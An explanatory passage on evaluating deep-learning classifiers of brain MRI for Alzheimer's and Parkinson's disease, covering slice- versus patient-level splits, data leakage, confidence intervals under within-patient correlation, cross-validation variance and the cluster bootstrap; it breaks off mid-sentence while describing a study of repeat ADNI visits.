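# Judging Deep Learning on Brain Scans When There Are Many Slices and Few Patients

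## Scans, slices and patients: how a brain-scan classifier is trained and scored

A brain-scan classifier is a program that takes an image of a person's brain and returns a diagnosis, such as Alzheimer's disease or no dementia. Most classifiers built in the past decade use deep learning, in which the program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers match the diagnoses attached to a set of example images, rather than following rules written by people. Alzheimer's disease is a common target, and papers on it regularly report accuracies above 99%.

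Those figures are hard to interpret because one person can supply hundreds of images. A study with tens of thousands of images may include only a few hundred people, and only two or three with the rarest diagnosis. How far a reported accuracy can be trusted depends largely on how the researchers handled the difference between the number of images and the number of people.

### From a person to a stack of images

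Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and pulses of radio waves to draw a faint signal from the hydrogen in the body, which a computer turns into a three-dimensional image. The image is made of voxels, small boxes with one brightness value each, much as a photograph is made of pixels. A scan means one such image of one person's brain from one acquisition. According to *Quantum Model Parallelism for MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Stages* (Akpinar and Oduncuoglu, 2026), dementia researchers rely on MRI because it needs no ionizing radiation, distinguishes soft tissues well, and shows the brain shrinkage and widened ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities) that accompany Alzheimer's disease.

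A slice is a two-dimensional image cut from a scan. *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* (Marcus, Wang and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical case, in which the scanner recorded 128 slices from one side of the head to the other, each 1.25 millimetres thick and 256 by 256 pixels. Software can combine these into one block and cut it in another direction, which gives up to 256 images a millimetre apart. Anatomy changes little over a millimetre, so neighbouring slices look almost the same.

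OASIS-1, the data set that Marcus and colleagues released, covers 416 people aged 18 to 96. Clinicians had diagnosed very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease in 100 of them, all over 60. Two other public cohorts are often used in this field. ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, is a multi-site study that began in 2004 and follows healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia over time. The team that built *MEMOIR-VLM*, a 2026 model combining images with text, found 2,363 people in ADNI with a valid diagnosis and a suitable scan. PPMI, the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, has followed people with Parkinson's disease, people at raised risk of it and healthy volunteers since 2010.

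The diagnoses in OASIS-1 come from the Clinical Dementia Rating. A clinician interviews the person and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgment and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. An overall rating of 0 means no dementia, 0.5 very mild, 1 mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe dementia. The rating describes how a person copes with daily life, not what the scan shows. Researchers who train on slices nevertheless assign it to every slice from that person, including slices in which the disease may have left no visible trace.

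*Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why researchers still cut scans into slices. The first is that the most successful image-recognition networks were trained on photographs and take two-dimensional input, so a researcher can adapt one to slices instead of training a new network from scratch. The second is that slicing produces more training examples, though it adds no people. For *HyperTransFusion*, another 2026 model, a team turned 102 ADNI participants into 10,000 labelled images, about 98 per person, to get enough data for deep learning. But slicing discards information about how structures connect from one slice to the next, and when Wen and colleagues compared several designs under the same conditions, the networks that used three-dimensional input did better than the one that used slices.

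### What a convolutional network does with a slice

The usual tool is a convolutional neural network. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers called weights, perhaps three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products:

output(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b) + bias,

where x is the image, w the filter, and the sum runs over the cells of the filter. It then moves the filter along and repeats the sum, until it has a new grid of numbers covering the whole image. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives large values wherever the image brightens from left to right, for instance where dark ventricle fluid meets brighter tissue. A layer holds many filters. An activation function, which in its simplest form sets negative results to zero, follows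 the filters, and pooling shrinks the grids by keeping, say, the largest value in each small block. The next layer applies its own filters to the result. Early layers thus respond to edges and dots, and later ones to larger shapes composed of them.

In *ConvNeXt–KAN*, Islam, Hossen and colleagues (2026) resize each slice to 224 by 224 pixels and copy its grey values into three channels, because the network is built for colour photographs, which have red, green and blue channels. The layers reduce the slice to 768 numbers, and a final part of the network converts these into four scores, one for each stage of dementia. The softmax formula then turns the scores o into probabilities that add up to one: p(c) = exp(o(c)) / Σ exp(o(k)).

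Training shows the network labelled slices and adjusts all its weights, about 28 million in this case, in small steps that raise the probability it assigns to the correct label. The network can learn any pattern that correlates with the label. If skull shape or brain age predicts the diagnosis in the training images, the network learns to use it as readily as signs of the disease.

A network pretrained on photographs starts with useful filters for edges and textures, and the advantage can be large. In *A Computer Vision Hybrid Approach*, Hoque, Karmaker and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on slices from OASIS-1. A pretrained ResNet50 reached 98.8% accuracy, while their own network, which was not pretrained, reached 77.7%. Since 77.8% of the slices came from non-demented people, their network had apparently learned little beyond answering "non-demented" every time.

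### Training, testing and the usual measures

A network with millions of weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so researchers divide their data into three sets. They use the training data to set the weights, the validation data to make choices such as how long to train the network and which design to keep, and the test data for a single, final measurement. Wen and colleagues left their test sets untouched until the end of peer review. They define data leakage as the use of test data in any part of the training process. Leakage makes the final measurement too optimistic, because the network is then tested with information it would not have about a new patient.

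A separate test set is hard to spare in a small cohort, because the people in it can't be used for training. Varoquaux and Colliot, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, describe cross-validation as a way to use more of the data for both training and testing. In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, for example, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) divided 235 people from OASIS-1 into five parts, or folds, of 47. They trained five networks on whole scans, each time leaving out a different fold and testing on it, so each person was tested once. The accuracies they report correspond to 36, 34, 30, 36 and 34 people classified correctly out of 47, a difference of six people between the best and worst folds. Overall, 170 of the 235 people were classified correctly, or 72.3%.

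Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right. It mixes two abilities that matter separately in medicine. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. With TP and FN for the diseased cases it catches and misses, and TN and FP for the healthy cases it clears and wrongly flags,

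sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), specificity = TN / (TN + FP), accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + TN + FP).

*Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease Using 3D and 2D Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Goel, Sharma and Zheng, shows how far accuracy, specificity and sensitivity can diverge. They tested a small network called BrainNet2D on 8,296 slices, 1,708 of them from people with dementia. Its accuracy was 80.9%, but a rule that called every slice healthy would have scored 79.4%. Its specificity was 92.3% and its sensitivity only 37.0%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the slices from people with dementia.

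Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a threshold, the probability of disease above which the classifier labels a case as diseased. Lowering the threshold catches more patients but also flags more healthy people. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. BrainNet2D had an AUC of 0.856, higher than the 0.777 of VGG16, a pretrained network in the same comparison that caught 91.5% of the patients' slices. BrainNet2D therefore ranked slices fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the patients' slices but also produced more false alarms.

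### What to split and what to count

These definitions all refer to "cases", but it is not obvious what counts as a case when the data are slices. Researchers have to decide this once when they divide the data and again when they calculate the score, and papers often treat the two decisions as one.

The unit of splitting is the item that researchers assign to either the training set or the test set, such as a slice or a patient. In a slice-level split, they divide all the slices at random, so one person's slices can end up in both sets. *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of early Parkinson's disease, traces this practice to general computer vision, where splitting images at random maximizes the number of training examples. This does little harm with photographs of unrelated objects, but with brain slices it leaks information about people in the test set into training and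 inflates the measured accuracy. In a patient-level split, all of a person's data stay in one set.

The unit of scoring is what researchers count as right or wrong, which can be each slice or each person. To score people, they combine each person's slices into one diagnosis, by majority vote or by averaging the predicted probabilities. The two scores can differ. For example, a classifier might get 70% of the slices right in a test of ten people with equally many slices each. If it gets 70% of every person's slices right, a majority vote diagnoses all ten people correctly. If it instead gets every slice right for seven people and every slice wrong for the other three, the vote misdiagnoses those three.

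How researchers split the data does not determine what they count when scoring. Goel and colleagues split by patient but counted slices. Sifat and colleagues, in a side experiment on slices, report 79.25% on 53 test people, which is 42 out of 53, so they evidently counted people. Hoque and colleagues divided images at random and counted images. Scoring by person would not fix a split by slice, even though it might look careful, because the classifier would still have trained on other slices from the people it was diagnosing.

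### 86,437 slices from 366 people

Many researchers use a version of OASIS-1 from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, instead of the original scans. Someone has already cut the scans in this version into ordinary image files and sorted them by dementia rating. The Kaggle version remains popular. *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection in single-view MRI* (2026) uses it to compare ten networks, and Islam and colleagues published their results on it in October 2026. Sifat and colleagues traced the slices back to the people they came from. Their counts of people and slices appear here, with the number of scans that the slice counts imply.

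| Diagnosis | People | Scans | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 285 | 1,102 | 67,222 |
| Very mild dementia | 58 | 225 | 13,725 |
| Mild dementia | 21 | 82 | 5,002 |
| Moderate dementia | 2 | 8 | 488 |
| Total | 366 | 1,417 | 86,437 |

Hoque and colleagues report that the collection keeps slices 100 to 160 of each scan, which makes 61, and every slice count in the table is a multiple of 61. Dividing the total by 61 gives 1,417 scans, nearly four per person. OASIS's *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (2007), the fact sheet for the data, explains that the scanning team repeated the same scan three or four times in a single session to average the repeats into one cleaner image. The Kaggle version keeps the repeats as separate scans. A typical participant therefore appears in about 240 images, including neighbouring slices a millimetre apart and up to four pictures of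 the same slice from one visit.

Each scan in the collection has 61 slices, so a split that keeps scans whole must put a multiple of 61 slices in each part. The parts that Goel and colleagues tested on meet this condition (6,588, 1,220 and 488 slices). Hoque and colleagues, whose best model reached 99.99%, tested on 12,966 slices. This is not a multiple of 61, so their split must have cut through at least one scan.

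The OASIS file names seem to identify individual people, although Islam and colleagues write that they could not split by patient because the collection has no such identifiers. OASIS names its files by person, session and repeat. For example, a slice on the data-sharing site Hugging Face is named OAS1_0351_MR1_mpr-1_160.jpg, which stands for person 351, first session, first repeat, slice 160.

The people labelled "non-demented" tend to be much younger than the patients. OASIS-1 contains only 98 non-demented people aged 60 or over, so at least 187 of the 285 in the Kaggle version are under 60 and younger than any patient. In *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), which uses 405 of the OASIS-1 participants, the mean age is 76.2 for those with Alzheimer's disease and 44.8 for those without. Healthy brains also shrink with age, so a classifier that detected only signs of age would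 still separate most of the healthy people from the patients.

A smaller Kaggle collection very probably shows the same people as OASIS-1. *XDEMENTNET* (Lincoln and Maswood, 2025) describes the Kaggle collection as 6,400 images, 32 from each of 200 people, of whom 70 have very mild, 28 mild and 2 moderate dementia. OASIS-1 has exactly 70, 28 and 2 such patients. The paper reports accuracies above 99% on both collections, but if the people are the same, these results do not amount to success in two cohorts.

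Even a careful split leaves few people to test on. Goel and colleagues measured sensitivity on 1,708 patient slices, but those slices come from 28 scans, which at three or four scans each means between seven and nine patients. What can a doctor infer about the next patient from an accuracy measured on data like these?

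## What statistics says about thousands of slices from few patients

Accuracy on a test set estimates how often the classifier would be right in the wider population. A second test set from the same population would give a somewhat different figure. The size of the difference depends mainly on the number of people tested, and very little on the number of slices taken from each.

### The margin of error of an accuracy

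Write 1 for every person the classifier diagnoses correctly and 0 for every person it gets wrong. If it is right about a share p of the population, the result for one randomly chosen person has mean p. Its squared distance from that mean is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages out at p(1 − p). This average is the variance. The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct diagnoses among n people has variance n·p(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error:

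SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Unless n is small or p is close to 0 or 1, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy in about 95% of repetitions. Researchers report this range as a 95% confidence interval.

In the slice experiment by Sifat and colleagues, the network classified 42 of 53 test people correctly, or 79%. The standard error is 5.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 90%. A rule that called everyone non-demented would correctly classify 77.9% of the 366 people in that collection, which is well inside the interval. The test therefore gives no good reason to think that the network beats the rule.

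The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many people. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of confidence intervals, found that classification needs much larger samples than segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. According to the study, this is probably because a diagnosis scored as right or wrong yields one bit of information per person, while an outline yields roughly one bit per voxel.

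### What more slices of the same person add

The derivation above relies on independence, and slices of one brain are not independent. Suppose the test includes m slices from each person, and whether the classifier gets one slice right correlates at r with whether it gets another slice of the same person right. (Neighbouring slices will correlate more than distant ones, so r stands for the average over all pairs.) The sum of a person's m results then has m variances of p(1 − p) and also m(m − 1) covariances of r·p(1 − p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

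p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it more generally as the variance of a clustered sample divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of slices by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally precise.

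In the ten-person example from the previous section, r is about 0 for the classifier that gets 70% of every person's slices right, and 1 for the classifier that gets seven people entirely right and three entirely wrong. In the second case, a person's other slices add no information once the first has been scored.

The Kaggle collection has about 236 slices per person, so 53 test people provide 12,508 slices. The margins at an accuracy of 79% are as follows.

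| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,508 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 511 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 118.5 | 106 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 212.5 | 59 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 236 | 53 | 10.9 |

A researcher who puts the number of slices into the binomial formula assumes the top row applies. If the truth is near the bottom row, the reported margin is about 15 times too small. Finer slicing doesn't help, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by r. At r = 0.5, even a million slices from these 53 people would be equivalent to no more than 106 independent ones.

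Studies of other body parts give an idea of how strongly measurements from the same patient are correlated. *Are arch width measurements from Invisalign arch width tables reliable?*, a dental study, used 24 measurements from each of 35 patients, 840 in total. The correlations within a patient were between 0.37 and 0.46, so the 840 measurements were worth about 72 to 88 independent ones. *Evaluating Multimodal Vision Frontier Models for Grading Neuroforaminal Stenosis*, a test of AI models on spine MRI, graded ten nerve openings per patient. With an assumed correlation of 0.25, it needed 487 openings to match 150 independent ones. The measurements in these studies came from different places along the jaw or spine, whereas brain slices a millimetre apart, some of them repeat pictures of the same slice, look far more alike. A higher correlation is therefore plausible for brain slices, although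 it also depends on the classifier.

Significance tests have the same problem. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites work by Obuchowski showing that tests that ignore the correlation within patients too often indicate differences that don't exist.

Whether to count slices or people depends on the clinical context, as *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (2012), a tutorial for radiologists, explains. For a program that marks lesions, a score per image may be the right measure. But dementia is a diagnosis of a person, so n is 53 when measuring how many people the classifier diagnoses correctly, whatever the value of r.

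### A test set of four people

*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* shows how small n can get. The study used functional MRI scans, which record the brain repeatedly over several minutes, from 20 people with early signs of Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy controls. Slicing every scan at every time point produced several thousand images. The patient-level split put 32 people in training and four in validation, leaving two patients and two controls for the test.

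A classifier that guesses by tossing a coin for each of four people has 16 equally likely outcomes. It gets all four people right in one outcome and exactly three right in four others, so it scores at least 75% in 5 of 16 cases, or 31% of the time.

Even a perfect score on four patients would prove little. The standard error formula doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when the observed accuracy is 100%. The exact method instead sets the lower limit at the true accuracy that would produce four correct diagnoses out of four 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁴ = 0.025 gives p = 0.398, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 100% and includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin. For three correct out of four, the interval runs from 19% to 99%.

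The study tested on four people but scored each slice separately, which is how it could report an accuracy of 67.2% for MobileNet, a small network, and 63.0% for Inception-ResNet-V2, a much larger one. If the four people had similar numbers of slices, each person accounts for about 25 percentage points, so the 4.2-point gap between the networks is about a sixth of one person's slices. The study concludes that small networks generalize more reliably when patients are scarce. That may well be true, but a test on four people can't establish it.

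The researcher then repeated the random split several times and chose the one with the highest test accuracy, on which MobileNet reached 81.2%. Across all the splits, its accuracy ranged from the high 50s to just over 80%, with a mean in the mid-60s. The paper identifies the 81.2% as a best case. Reporting only that split would have overstated the network's typical result by about 15 points.

With only four people in the test set, repeated testing will eventually produce a perfect score by luck. Random guessing has a 1/16 chance of classifying all four correctly, so the chance of at least one perfect score in k independent tests is 1 − (15/16)^k, which is 48% for ten tests and 72% for twenty. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65% has an 86% chance of at least one perfect score in ten tests.

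Splits of the same 40 people overlap, so they are not quite independent tests, but the overlap changes little. A classifier might always be right about the same ten of the 20 patients and the same ten of the 20 controls, and wrong about everyone else. A test set of two patients and two controls can be chosen in 190 × 190 = 36,100 ways, and the classifier gets everyone right in 2,025 of them. Ten random splits have a 44% chance of including at least one of these perfect scores, although the classifier is right about only half the people.

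### Why cross-validation does not settle the matter

In the five-fold cross-validation by Sifat and colleagues, the networks classified 170 of 235 people correctly. If those 235 results were independent, the accuracy would have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

The paper gives the result as 72.34% ± 4.66%. In this common format, the second number is easy to mistake for a margin of error, but here it is the standard deviation of the five fold accuracies. We can learn little about the method from it, because five groups of 47 people would typically show a standard deviation of about 6.5 points by chance alone, even if the same unchanging classifier diagnosed them all.

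Some researchers also divide the standard deviation by √5, as if the five folds were independent experiments. The folds are dependent because any two of the training sets share 141 of their 188 people, and each person tested in one fold helps to train the networks in the other four. One unusual patient can therefore affect the results of every fold.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance. Take n people in folds of f people each, and give each person an error of 0 or 1. Let σ² be the variance of a single error, ω the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The variance of the average error is then

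σ²/n + ω(f − 1)/n + γ(n − f)/n.

With 235 people in folds of 47, the formula divides σ² by 235 but multiplies γ by 0.8. If errors in different folds have a correlation of 0.01 and ω is zero, the true variance is almost three times what the binomial formula gives.

Estimating γ from the results would help, but a single run of cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of the variance. An estimate would have to combine squared errors, products of two errors from the same fold, and products of two errors from different folds. On average these equal σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the true error rate. Matching the variance formula requires weights of 1/n, (f − 1)/n and (n − f)/n. These weights add up to 1, which leaves an extra μ² that only weights adding up to 0 would remove. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not help, because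 the repetitions reuse the same people and are not independent.

A practical compromise comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They enlarge the standard error by adding the ratio of test to training cases under the root:

SE = s · √( 1/K + n_test/n_train ),

where K is the number of folds or splits and s the standard deviation of their accuracies. For the 235 people, s is 5.2 points (dividing by K − 1, where the paper's 4.66 divides by K). The uncorrected standard error is 2.3 points, and the corrected one is 5.2 × √(1/5 + 47/188) = 3.5. With only five folds, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, so the correction raises the margin from 6.5 to 9.7 points.

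The correction is a rule of thumb that Nadeau and Bengio derived for repeated random splits and other researchers have applied to folds. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, object that it never estimates the covariance that makes a correction necessary. In their simulation, a model classified 90 cases using 1,000 measurements for each, only four of them informative. The usual intervals, meant to miss the true error rate 10% of the time, missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. That factor is specific to their simulation, but if it applied to the 235 people, it would widen the binomial margin from 5.7 points to about 9, close to the corrected figure. They propose a further round of cross-validation inside the training data, which estimates the error of the procedure directly and gave roughly correct intervals in many of their examples.

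In the same paper, Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation comes closer to measuring the average accuracy of models trained on many other data sets of the same size than the accuracy of the model a researcher has just trained. Someone comparing two training methods needs that average, but a hospital installing a particular network needs to know that network's accuracy, which the cross-validation score estimates less precisely.

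Retraining the network on the same split with new random starting values adds even less. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) tested on 26 patients and used such reruns only to check whether training was stable, because they do not add independent test cases. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) treats the spread between its fold models with the same caution. One of its test sets held 12 scans from only six patients. With six patients, the smallest p-value its exact test could produce was 1/32. Correcting for four comparisons raised this to 0.125, so no result on those patients could have been statistically significant, however much better the new method was.

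### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The design effect formula needs a value for r and assumes that everyone has the same number of slices. The cluster bootstrap needs neither and works for any score, including sensitivity and AUC. It imitates drawing a new test set by resampling the people already tested. The procedure, which *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* sets out for the AUC, is as follows.

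1. List the people in the test set, each with all their slices, the correct diagnosis and the network's answers. The network itself stays as it is.
2. Draw as many people from the list as it contains, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people come up twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Take every slice of each person drawn. Someone drawn twice contributes two copies of all their slices.
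4. Calculate the score on this new collection exactly as on the original one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times and sort the scores. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

Each draw from the 53 people contains about 34 different people. Since a person's slices are always drawn together, every draw preserves their correlation and nobody has to estimate it. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 12,508 single slices, so nearly everyone would appear in every draw, and the interval would shrink towards the 0.7 points in the top row of the table. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* explains why to draw patients and then keep all their findings, because chance determines which patients enter a study but not which lesions a given patient has.

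In *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection in High-Risk Groups Receiving Immunosuppressive Therapy*, repeated cross-validation produced several predictions for each person, and resampling people instead of predictions made the intervals for the AUC about 2.6 times as wide. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports intervals that were typically 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide. For one complication in that study, the 21 positive cases came from four patients. The AUC was 0.71, and the interval based on patients ran from 0.43, which is worse than guessing, to 0.99, which is almost perfect.

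Drawing patients at random can leave out a rare diagnosis entirely. The Kaggle collection includes two people with moderate dementia, and about 13% of draws from all 366 people would miss both, leaving no cases from which to calculate a sensitivity. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, avoid this problem by drawing patients separately within each diagnosis. Sensitivity can then be calculated for every draw, but two patients are still too few for an informative estimate.

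Step 5 uses the percentile method to read the interval off the sorted scores. An alternative, the basic bootstrap, flips that interval around the measured score, which can push the upper end above 100% when accuracy is near 100%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* found the basic bootstrap almost always the least reliable of the methods compared.

No version of the bootstrap can account for variation that is absent from the test set. If a classifier gets four people out of four right, every resample of those four also scores 100%, so the interval has zero width, whereas the exact method gives 40% to 100%. The bootstrap also leaves out random variation between training runs, because it never retrains the network. The lesion study with six patients partly addressed this by randomly sampling the models from its five folds as well as its patients.

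### Bias and imprecision

All these calculations concern imprecision, which is how much a score varies around its average across possible test sets. Leakage raises the average itself, and testing more slices or people does not remove this bias. The expected squared error of a score is its squared bias plus its variance, and a standard error covers only the variance.

Wen and colleagues deliberately split slices at random, and the leakage produced a large bias with no visible scatter. The network's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 1.00 in every fold, but only 0.75 on ADNI participants they had kept apart. A reader who took the spread between folds as the uncertainty would have concluded that the result was exact. A cluster bootstrap of the leaked predictions would not have revealed the problem either, because every resample would also have had a balanced accuracy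 of 1.00.

The four-person test, by contrast, gives an unbiased but very imprecise score when it uses a single random split by patient. The score becomes biased only if someone looks at several results and keeps the best.

That can happen inside cross-validation too, without anyone comparing splits. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, gave classifiers pure random noise, on which the true accuracy is 50%. When they used all the data to choose the most promising measurements and settings before cross-validating, the estimated accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples but still present with 1,000 cases. When they repeated every choice using only the training part of each fold, the estimate stayed close to 50% at every sample size.

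The size of a leakage bias is an estimate, so it needs its own interval. Li and Oluwadare trained four networks on 3,064 slices from 233 people with brain tumours, once with a slice-level split and once with a patient-level split. They used the same bootstrap draws of patients for both, so a draw with many difficult patients lowered both scores and had little effect on the difference between them. The slice-level split raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points, depending on the network. For ResNet50 the increase was 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 6.7.

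## Experiments that split the same scans by slice and by patient

Li and Oluwadare found a gap of about four points for brain tumours, which is small for this kind of comparison. Other teams have also trained the same network design on different splits of one set of scans. For Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, most of them scored 20 to 55 points higher when the same person could be in both training and test data.

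### Three networks and five cohorts

The broadest comparison comes from Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They used scans from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy controls in OASIS-1, the same numbers from ADNI, and 100 people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease and 100 controls from PPMI. They also used a small cohort of 17 Parkinson's patients and 17 controls from the Versilia hospital in Italy. To test other samples of that size, they drew ten random subsets of 17 patients and 17 controls from the 200 OASIS participants, because a result on so few people could depend on who was in the sample. Patients and controls had similar average ages in the OASIS, ADNI, PPMI and Versilia cohorts, so the networks could make little use of age to tell them apart, unlike in the Kaggle version of OASIS-1.

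From each scan they kept only the eight horizontal slices with the highest entropy, which is high when a slice contains many different grey values. They trained three networks pretrained on photographs: a VGG16 with only its last three layers retrained, a VGG16 with all its layers retrained, and a ResNet-18.

The team used nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets one fold aside for testing, and an inner cross-validation on the remaining data chooses the training settings, here from 20 combinations. The paper gives the number of folds as five in one place and ten in another. Nesting prevents the selection bias that Vabalas and colleagues measured, but not the bias from having the same person's slices in both the training and test data. With five folds split by slice, a test slice has on average 5.6 of that person's other seven slices in the training data.

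The accuracies below are per slice under both splits, so the gaps do not come from scoring different units. Each range covers the three networks.

| Cohort | People | Patient-level split (%) | Slice-level split (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.0–68.9 | 94.2–99.0 | 28–31 |
| OASIS subsets, Alzheimer's | 34 | 54.3–57.5 | 99.0–99.3 | 41–45 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.5–70.1 | 95.2–96.9 | 25–29 |
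| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 46.9–48.2 | 94.0–96.1 | 46–48 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43.0–53.9 | 92.6–97.8 | 41–55 |

The differences printed in the paper for ResNet-18 on ADNI and PPMI do not match the accuracies next to them, so the gaps here are calculated from the accuracies. The 55-point gap in the abstract for the Versilia cohort is the largest of three, which average 46 points.

Half the people in each Parkinson's cohort were patients, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a network tends to get all of a person's slices right or all of them wrong, the margin of error is about 7 points with 200 people and 17 points with 34. The Parkinson's scores under a patient-level split are therefore what we would expect from networks that had learned nothing useful about the disease. With a slice-level split, the same designs scored 93% to 98%, and about 95% even when the team assigned the diagnoses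 at random.

In 2017, Hon and Khan reported an accuracy of 96.25% with VGG16 on scans of 200 people from the OASIS cohort. Yagis and colleagues used the same 200 people and got 94% and 97% with their two versions of VGG16 when they split by slice, but 66% with both when they split by patient. The code published with the 2017 paper confirms that Hon and Khan split by slice.

Cutting the OASIS cohort from 200 people to 34 lowered the patient-level score by 11 to 12 points for every network, as expected with less training data. But the slice-level score rose by 5.0 and 2.3 points for the two versions of VGG16 and stayed at 99.0% for ResNet-18. A researcher who looked only at slice-level scores could have concluded that 34 people were enough.

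These gaps may be somewhat too large, because the networks overfitted heavily under the patient-level split. On the 200 OASIS participants, they classified 95% to 100% of their training slices correctly but only 66% to 69% of the test slices. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the overfitting might have raised the patient-level scores and narrowed the gap.

Other patient-level results on OASIS-1 suggest that the gap would not have closed. Sifat and colleagues cite a study by Tufail and colleagues in which two other slice networks reached 63% to 65%, and their own whole-scan network reached 72.3%. The studies used different selections of people, so the comparison is rough. But even if a network could have reached 72% on the 200 people, the slice-level scores would still have been at least 22 points too high.

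### How the leaked network performs on new people

Wen and colleagues got a perfect cross-validation score with a slice-level split, but the score fell to 75% on new people. They also tried a patient-level split, so we can tell whether leakage harms the network or only inflates its score. They took the first scans of about 460 ADNI participants, either healthy or with Alzheimer's disease, cut each scan into 129 slices, and retrained the last layers of a ResNet-18 under each split. They then tested the networks from both splits on three groups not used in training: 200 other ADNI participants, an Australian cohort called AIBL, and older people from OASIS. The table gives the balanced accuracy as a percentage, averaged over the networks from the five folds.

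| Split used in cross-validation | Cross-validation | New ADNI participants | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 79 | 76 | 76 | 65 |
| By slice | 100 | 75 | 80 | 68 |

The cross-validation scores for the two splits differ by 21 points. Wen and colleagues combined the predictions for each person's slices into one diagnosis by weighted vote, so scoring by person instead of by slice evidently did not prevent this gap.

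They comment that the leaked model "did not generalize well". That is true relative to its perfect cross-validation score, but the model did about as well on new people as the network from the patient-level split, and slightly better in two of the three groups. The slice-level split invalidated the measurement without making the network noticeably worse. So a paper with a leaked accuracy of 99% may describe a network as good as any other of its kind, but readers can't tell from that figure how good the network is.

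The results on new people also help answer a general objection to paired experiments, that changing the split changes the training data too. Under a slice-level split, the network trains on some slices from nearly everyone in the cohort, while under a patient-level split with five folds, it trains on all the slices from four fifths of them. Seeing a greater variety of brains could improve the network, and then part of the gap would not be an error. But any such improvement should also appear on new people, where networks trained under the slice-level split scored between one point worse and four points better. That could explain only a small part of a 21-point gap.

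### Repeat visits

Using whole scans, or one slice from each, does not solve the problem if people are scanned more than once. ADNI participants return for years, so a researcher who splits the scans at random can put one of a person's scans in the training set and another in the test set.

*Alzheimer's Disease Brain MRI Classification* (Fung, Guan and colleagues, 2019) used 2,731 ADNI scans from 657 people to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. The team trained a three-dimensional network on whole scans and a two-dimensional one on a single middle slice from each scan, so neighbouring slices could not leak between the training and test sets. Every split had 2,074 scans for training and validation and 657 for testing. The team assigned the scans in three ways: at random, by patient, or by visit history, with each person's last visit in the test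 set and all earlier visits in training.

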